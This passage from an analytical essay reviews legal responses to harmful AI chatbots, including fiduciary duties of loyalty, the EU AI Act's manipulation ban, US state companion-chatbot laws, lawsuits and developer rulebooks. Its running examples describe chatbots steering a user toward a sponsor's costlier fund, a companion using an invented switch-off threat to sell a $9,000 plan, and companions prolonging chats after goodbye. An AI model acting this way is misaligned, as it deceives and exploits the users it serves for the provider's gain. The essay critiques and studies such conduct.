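Advice tilted much further toward the sponsor would also pass a comparison with no advice. If the sponsor's fund charged 2% a year, the driver would end up with $36,122, which is $15,942 less than with the cheaper fund but still far more than in the savings account. By this measure, any fee below 4% would leave him better off than having no adviser. He couldn't tell from the conversation how much he was paying for the advice, because the chatbot could explain shares, debts and emergency savings equally well whichever fund it recommended.

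## Which duties and rules would protect users' consent?

The bus driver couldn't see what he lost through the chatbot's biased recommendation, and a "Sponsored" label wouldn't have told him. He needed an adviser that wasn't allowed to bias its recommendations. The law already restricts lawyers, trustees and some financial advisers in this way, and several scholars want to extend the restriction to AI providers. Legislators have mostly preferred narrower rules, such as requiring reminders that a chatbot isn't human.

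These proposals address different problems. A user may lack important information, be under pressure, depend on the product, or be stuck with unfair terms, and a rule that helps with one of these problems may do nothing for the others.

### A duty of loyalty

Balkin (2014), in *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age*, pointed out that fiduciaries such as doctors, lawyers and accountants owe clients loyalty in handling information as well as money, so they may not use what clients confide against those clients. He proposed treating some online services the same way, with duties that depend on the kind of trust and dependence each service encourages. A search engine, for example, might owe much less than a psychotherapist. Because legislators would find it hard to draw these lines, he suggested letting companies volunteer for the status in return for tax breaks or legal immunities.

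Under this proposal, the retired teacher would have a good case against her provider for using her evening conversations to set her price. She would have a much weaker case if the provider had charged everyone $50, because a duty of loyalty limits how a company may use what it knows about a customer but doesn't set a fair price.

In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, Khan and Pozen (2019) doubt that the idea of information fiduciaries suits companies like Facebook. In *Symposium*, a summary of the article, they explain that the directors of such companies already owe loyalty to shareholders, who often profit from what is bad for users. A company whose only paying customers are advertisers has little reason to put users first. They add that Facebook offers access to a network rather than expert judgement. They also note that clients normally understand the main terms of a fiduciary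 relationship, whereas over two-thirds of Facebook's users didn't know that it collected data to classify their interests. Finally, they fear that the proposal would distract from reforms aimed at the companies' business models and market power.

Directors' duties to shareholders don't rule out a duty to users. Directors must already obey safety and tax law even when this lowers profits, and a duty to users would be one more legal limit. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) note in *Designing Loyalty* that healthcare and finance companies already balance duties to patients or clients against duties to shareholders. Separately, a privacy scholar argues on the blog TeachPrivacy that Khan and Pozen took the idea of fiduciary duties too literally, because lawmakers can adapt fiduciary concepts without applying the whole body of fiduciary law.

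The worry about business models is more serious. A provider can be loyal and still make money from subscriptions, but a duty of loyalty would force one that earns its income by steering users towards sponsors to find another source. The driver would benefit if the provider switched to openly charging a $50 fee, but would lose out if it shut down.

### Why AI advisers may be different

Marks thinks the original proposal failed because platforms lacked three things that fiduciary law has always required: a defined purpose, a meaningful delegation by the user, and vulnerability that comes from trust. AI systems sold as therapists, advisers and companions have all three. This also answers one of Khan and Pozen's objections, because the driver's chatbot gave him individual advice and needed information about his debts to do so.

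A general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT has no single purpose, but that does not necessarily put it back in Facebook's position. Marks would determine its role from how the company markets and designs it, how it presents itself in conversation, and how people actually rely on it. The company would then owe duties only within that role. If a chatbot agreed to help a user choose a pension, the company would owe the user loyalty in that choice, even if the user had also used the chatbot for unrelated tasks.

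The duty of loyalty that Marks describes would forbid kickbacks and the exploitation of emotional reliance, and companies couldn't escape it through standard terms of service. Clients can often release a fiduciary from a conflict by agreeing to it. Without the restriction on terms of service, users could unknowingly waive, with one click, a duty meant to protect them from uninformed consent.

Genasci Smith and colleagues propose narrower duties for companies whose AI agents carry out tasks such as booking travel. Companies would have to disclose commercial relationships that could affect an agent's choices, and could not steer users towards partners in ways that materially harm the users' interests. They would need informed consent to use users' data for anything beyond the task, and specific approval before certain high-stakes actions. These duties would apply only when an agent acts with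 authority a user has delegated to it. They would cover a chatbot that buys the driver's fund for him, but probably not the widower's companion, which mostly talks.

The two proposals also differ on who should act. Marks believes courts can recognise these duties now, as they have long done for new kinds of relationship. Genasci Smith and colleagues doubt that judges will do so for agents without legislation. Their brief also argues against relying on lawsuits because users can't see that an agent has steered them and usually lose too little to sue over. The driver, for example, would need someone else to discover the cheaper fund.

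*Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson, 2026) proposes building the fiduciary standard into the design of conversational agents as well as into law. Neither approach has a track record with AI yet. Experience with human professionals is only partly encouraging, since some lawyers and brokers are still disloyal, and their clients can at least question them in person, which AI users cannot do.

### Lessons from family law

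A duty of loyalty fits advice better than it fits affection. The widower doesn't want his companion to manage his affairs, and it is unclear what loyalty requires of a chatbot that he loves. In *AI Companions and Family Law*, Huntington suggests starting from the law that already deals with attachment.

Huntington argues that close relationships are the law's business. She says family law supports good relationships and intervenes in abusive or neglectful ones because both affect people's lives so deeply. She bases her argument on the user's attachment to an AI companion, which is real and leaves the user open to abuse and exploitation, and doesn't claim that the companion feels anything.

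Family law often has to correct an imbalance of power before a relationship can become less harmful, and she thinks the same is true between users and technology companies. She also notes that states license mental health professionals, while companies have sold therapy chatbots without any similar check. Licensing would help make up for users' ignorance, since few patients can judge a therapist's competence themselves.

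The comparison is limited because a spouse can be hurt by a separation and may need protection too, while an AI companion can't be hurt. That makes it easier to place duties on the provider alone. If extended to the end of the relationship, where family law has many rules and consumer law has few, Huntington's approach would support a legal duty to give attached users notice of changes and a copy of their chat history. The sudden change to Replika in 2023 shows why notice could help, though no study has tested whether notice reduces users' distress.

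### What the EU prohibits

The EU's AI Act contains the most direct prohibition on manipulation by AI. Article 5(1)(a) covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, which date from February 2025, a regulator must establish four things:

1. A company put the system on the market, put it into service or used it.
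2. The system used one of the three kinds of technique.
3. The technique aimed to distort people's behaviour, or had that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decided something they otherwise wouldn't have.
4. The resulting behaviour caused significant harm to someone, or was reasonably likely to.

Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to "age, disability or a specific social or economic situation", as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*. It too applies only where significant harm is reasonably likely, as Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* explains.

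These rules are broad in some ways. The Commission holds that Article 5(1)(a) covers manipulation that no human intended, including techniques that a system picked up in training. It also covers techniques that people notice but can't resist, which would include some uses of emotional leverage. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined €700 million.

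The sale of the $9,000 lifetime plan might well qualify, since an invented threat cost the widower most of his savings. Article 5(1)(b) fits him less well, because it doesn't mention grief or loneliness. In *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots*, Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys (2027) argue that the Act suits companion chatbots poorly because some vulnerabilities emerge only through months of interaction and so can't be listed in advance. A user who wasn't especially vulnerable when he signed up may be very vulnerable a year later because of the product itself.

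### Why a test of significant harm misses unfair gains

The teacher overpays by $38 a month, or $456 a year, but a regulator would struggle to call that significant harm to someone who has a good pension and still gains from the deal. If the provider did the same to a million customers, it would collect an extra $456 million a year without significantly harming any of them.

Any rule that requires serious harm will miss most mutually beneficial exploitation. A regulator could try to add the customers' losses together, since Article 5(1)(a) mentions significant harm to a group, but the Commission thinks the prohibitions should be interpreted narrowly because they carry the highest fines. Under Recital 29 of the Act, common and legitimate commercial practices, such as lawful advertising, aren't in themselves harmful manipulation.

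Every advertisement tries to influence people, so a regulator that could fine a company 7% of its turnover for any unfair influence would have enormous discretion. It is better to keep a high threshold for the heaviest penalties and use other rules for smaller wrongs. Some of these rules already exist, since the Commission stresses that EU consumer and data protection law still apply to AI systems.

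Under fiduciary law, a lawyer who trades shares on a client's confidential information breaches the duty of loyalty even if the client loses nothing, as Genasci Smith and colleagues point out. A rule against using private conversations to set prices could work the same way. The teacher would only have to show what the provider did with her messages, and wouldn't have to prove that the $50 price harmed her or that $12 was fair.

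American regulators have a more flexible test of harm than the AI Act. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer protection law, may act against a practice that causes substantial injury if consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury and the practice's benefits don't outweigh it. The agency said in 1980 that a small harm to many people can count as substantial. It could therefore add up the overcharges, though it would still have to treat an overcharge as an injury even when the buyer gained from the purchase.

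The EU may also fill some of the gap with its planned Digital Fairness Act, which is meant to tackle addictive design and personalised practices that exploit vulnerabilities. In April 2026, Goutbeek expected it in the second half of the year (*Who profits when AI earns your trust?*). Even if a proposal came then, the European Parliament and national governments would have to approve it before it bound any company.

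Goutbeek wants the Act to restrict advertising in AI products that people use for emotional support, impose a duty of care in emotionally sensitive settings, and set up independent safety ratings like those Euro NCAP gives cars. The advertising restriction would turn OpenAI's assurance about emotionally vulnerable conversations into a binding rule. The ratings would reduce users' ignorance, and they seem practical, since an agency could repeat De Freitas and colleagues' farewell tests every few months. The agency would also have to test long relationships, because an app may treat a customer of two years differently from a new one.

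### New York, California and the laws of 2026

American states have moved faster than Congress, but mostly in response to suicides and harm to children. New York passed the first law on companion chatbots in 2025, and California followed with SB 243. *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) compares the two laws. Both require providers to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts, for instance by referring users to crisis services. New York also requires a clear notice that the user is talking to a chatbot, at the start of a conversation and every three hours after that.

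California requires such a notice for adults only if a reasonable person might otherwise think the chatbot was human. If the provider knows a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours to take a break. *AB 1988* (2026), an analysis of a later bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, notes that anyone injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

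A reminder that the companion is an AI addresses ignorance of only that fact, which the widower has known since he uploaded his wife's messages. Under New York's law, he would read the reminder at the start of every evening's conversation and be just as attached. Fraser and colleagues consider the notices easy to provide and worth having because they may help some people, but point out that users can respond intensely to a chatbot even when they are fully aware of what it is.

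The three-hour interval is also too long for most people to see the break reminder. Goutbeek reports that the average Character.AI user spends 93 minutes a day in conversation, so someone who talked for twice that long without a break would see the reminder about once a day.

By the end of July 2026, governors had signed 16 more chatbot laws, according to JCOTS. Several states copied SB 243, and most of the bills required notices, crisis protocols and annual reports, banned chatbots from posing as licensed medical professionals, and gave enforcement to the state's attorney general. They generally limited manipulative design only for minors. The teacher and the widower would therefore get reminders and a crisis line, but not the limits on manipulative design, which are the rules most relevant to them.

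JCOTS also identifies weaknesses in these laws, which exempt many kinds of chatbot, use vague phrases such as "reasonable efforts", and rely on attorneys general who are short of staff and money. New York's definition may not cover ChatGPT, because it excludes systems that a company mainly designs and markets for research or efficiency. California's law excludes only systems that people use solely for those purposes, so it seems to cover ChatGPT.

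California's $1,000 minimum is the most promising part of these laws for small, widespread wrongs. Many people who wouldn't sue over $38 would sue over $1,000, and lawyers would take their cases. The payment now applies to missing notices and crisis protocols. If a legislature attached it to a ban on using private conversations to set prices, the teacher could enforce the ban herself.

JCOTS recommends that Virginia go further for adults. Companies would have to make leaving a chat or deleting an account as easy as staying. They would also have to limit flattery and turn off romantic features by default, though users could change these settings. The farewell experiments support making it easy to leave, which addresses pressure on users to stay, but they don't show how companies would respond to a ban. If a rule banned only pleading messages, a company might switch to hints, which are more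 effective. A good rule would therefore cover any attempt to prolong a conversation after the user has said goodbye.

### Investigations and lawsuits

In September 2025, the FTC ordered several companies, including OpenAI, Alphabet, Meta and Character.AI's owner, to explain how they test companion chatbots and limit harm to children. An inquiry like this can inform the public even if it leads to no penalty, because companies have to hand over evidence that outsiders can't otherwise get. Genasci Smith and colleagues describe the agency's earlier AI cases as mostly about false marketing, such as exaggerated claims for an "AI lawyer". Those cases didn't deal with a system that works as advertised but serves the company at the user's expense.

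The leading private lawsuit is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the Florida case over the death of a 14-year-old boy. It suggests that families can challenge the design of a companion chatbot as well as particular messages. In August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his death. According to Goutbeek, they allege that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times in conversations with him.

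States have brought cases too, and JCOTS lists several from 2026. Kentucky accuses Character.AI's owner of using addictive design to hook minors. Pennsylvania sued the same company over a chatbot called Emilie that presented itself as a doctor of psychiatry. Florida claims that OpenAI misled ordinary consumers about ChatGPT's clinical expertise and accuracy.

| Case | Main complaint | Closest defect |
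|---|---|---|
| *Garcia* and the Raine family's case | Design that contributed to a death | Dependence |
| Kentucky | Addictive design aimed at minors | Dependence and pressure |
| Pennsylvania | Posing as a psychiatrist | Ignorance |
| Florida | Misleading claims about expertise | Ignorance |

These cases involve a death, a child or a false claim, which courts know how to deal with. An adult who is merely overcharged or kept talking would find it much harder to win. *UK Laws Do Not Provide Effective Protection From Chatbot Harms* (Smakman, 2025) describes a legal analysis of four realistic British cases, including a user who becomes dependent on a wellbeing chatbot and another whose assistant makes poor financial decisions. The analysis found significant gaps in all four. Users can rarely get evidence of how the system behaved in their case, nobody has settled what standard of care a developer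 owes, and someone who trusts an assistant may never notice the problem.

American providers may also argue that the Constitution protects chatbot conversations as free speech, or that users have a right to receive them. JCOTS thought it was too early to know whether anyone would challenge the new state laws on these grounds. Balkin hoped that fiduciary duties would survive such a challenge, since a doctor has no free-speech right to reveal a patient's secrets. Khan and Pozen thought this advantage was largely illusory.

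### The rules that developers write for their models

The largest developers also publish rules for how their models should behave. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic wrote that Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, so that people return because it improves their lives and not out of compulsion. Claude should not encourage reliance that a person wouldn't endorse on reflection. It may appeal to emotions only when the appeal is accurate and relevant, and should treat any influence it would be uncomfortable disclosing as a warning sign. Businesses that build products on Claude may not use it to manipulate their users, for example through false urgency.

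That last rule would forbid the message about being switched off. The test of disclosure resembles Vrousalis's test for domination.

OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec. Under the February 2025 version, models should not pursue an agenda of their own by steering users, whether through psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts or selective emphasis. Fraser and colleagues report that OpenAI later added guidance on attachment, under which models should respect users' real-world relationships, avoid confirming unfounded beliefs and respond to signs of emotional reliance on the chatbot. They consider this the most sophisticated approach to unhealthy chatbot relationships so far, well ahead of the state laws.

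These documents address pressure and dependence more directly than any statute. But users can't enforce them, and a company can rewrite them when they become expensive to follow. A written rule also doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. Costello and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6, which was released after Anthropic had published the constitution, usually promoted conspiracy theories when researchers told it to.

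These rules also govern the model rather than the company. A companion could follow every rule in its conversations with the teacher while the provider's pricing software read the transcripts and charged her $50. Legislators could deal with the first problem by requiring companies to keep their published promises, so that a serious breach counted as deceiving customers. They would need separate rules for pricing.

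### Matching the rule to the defect

No single measure covers all four defects, and for most of them the evidence is indirect.

| Measure | Defect it mainly addresses | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder that the chatbot is an AI | Ignorance | Weak: nearly everyone in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment already knew |
| Disclosure of the chatbot's specific aim | Ignorance | In that experiment, it halved a campaign chatbot's influence |
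| Waiting period for large purchases | Pressure | AI persuasion fades over weeks, but nobody has tested a delay |
| No attempts to prolong a chat after goodbye | Pressure | Such attempts kept people talking in De Freitas and colleagues' experiments |
| Less warmth by default | Dependence | In Kirk and colleagues' trial, colder versions caused less attachment and no worse average well-being |
| Notice and portable chat history | Dependence and unfair terms | Plausible, but untested |
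| No pricing based on private conversations | Unfair terms | Untested; regulators would need access to pricing systems |
| Duty of loyalty | Ignorance, dependence and some unfair terms | Long use with human advisers, none with AI |

A waiting period would have helped the widower more than any notice. EU consumers can generally cancel an online purchase within 14 days, though they can lose this right for some digital products. For a $9,000 plan sold during an emotional conversation, it would make sense for the seller to take no payment for a week. But a delay does little for someone who still talks to the same chatbot every night that week, so the chatbot would also have to stop promoting the plan. Independent advice matters under the law of undue influence for similar reasons.

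Evidence on these harms is also thin. JCOTS found little evidence linking particular design features to emotional harm across the population, but still recommended legislation, partly because companies hold the data that would show whether such links exist. Its proposals include mandatory risk assessments, incident reports and a review after one year. Reviewing the rules is sensible because many of them are guesses, and without a review a useless on-screen reminder can remain in place for decades.

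### Paternalism and the loss of services people value

Adults may object that none of this is the government's business. The law mostly lets people spend their money unwisely, whether on lottery tickets, unreliable partners or exercise equipment they never use. Someone who finds an AI companion comforting may reasonably resent a rule that assumes they can't judge their own feelings. This objection is stronger here because many users are lonely, ill or bereaved, and have often been told that other people know what is good for them.

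Regulation can also take away what users value. Teo and colleagues note that a companion has to seem somewhat human to do its job, and that its benefits and harms probably both grow with how human it seems. A rule that makes companions less warm may therefore also make them less useful. When OpenAI and Replika's owner made their chatbots less intimate, partly out of concern for users, many people grieved. New York passed the first companion law but also gives free AI companions to older people. Huntington says that programme began with about 900 devices and now has $700,000 in the state budget.

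Rules can also deprive users of a service by raising the cost of supplying it. If new rules added $4 a month for audits, human reviewers and insurance, the teacher's companion would cost $9 to supply, and the provider would drop the student who would pay at most $8. The teacher could still buy it at $12. High fixed costs might also drive out small companies, leaving her with fewer alternatives and giving her provider more power over her.

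The objection is much stronger against some rules than others. If a user appeared to threaten self-harm or violence twice within 72 hours, the California bill AB 1988 would have stopped the chatbot from replying until a human had reviewed the conversation. This would override what the user wants, and could be defended only on the grounds that lives are at stake. A ban on romantic AI companions for all adults would also override what users want, but couldn't be defended on those grounds.

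Other rules restrict only the provider. Users lose no autonomy when a company is forbidden to read their messages to set their prices, or when a companion has to let them leave after they say goodbye. A libertarian might object that the teacher should be free to sell her data for a discount. She still could if the rule required a separate, specific agreement, although few people would agree to let a company use their loneliness to charge them more.

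Defaults that users can change fall between these extremes. JCOTS would let adults turn on romantic or more human-like features after creating an account. Adults could still have these features, but they would choose them deliberately instead of sliding gradually from asking for recipes to saying good night. The default would do less for users who are already attached, because they will switch the features back on at once. A provider could also nag everyone else into turning them on, so the default would have to come with a ban on nagging.

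Existing users need different treatment from new ones, because a safety rule imposed abruptly can hurt the people it is meant to protect. Fraser and colleagues recommend gradual changes with adequate notice. For the widower, that might mean his companion immediately stops asking him for money but keeps its present manner for several months.
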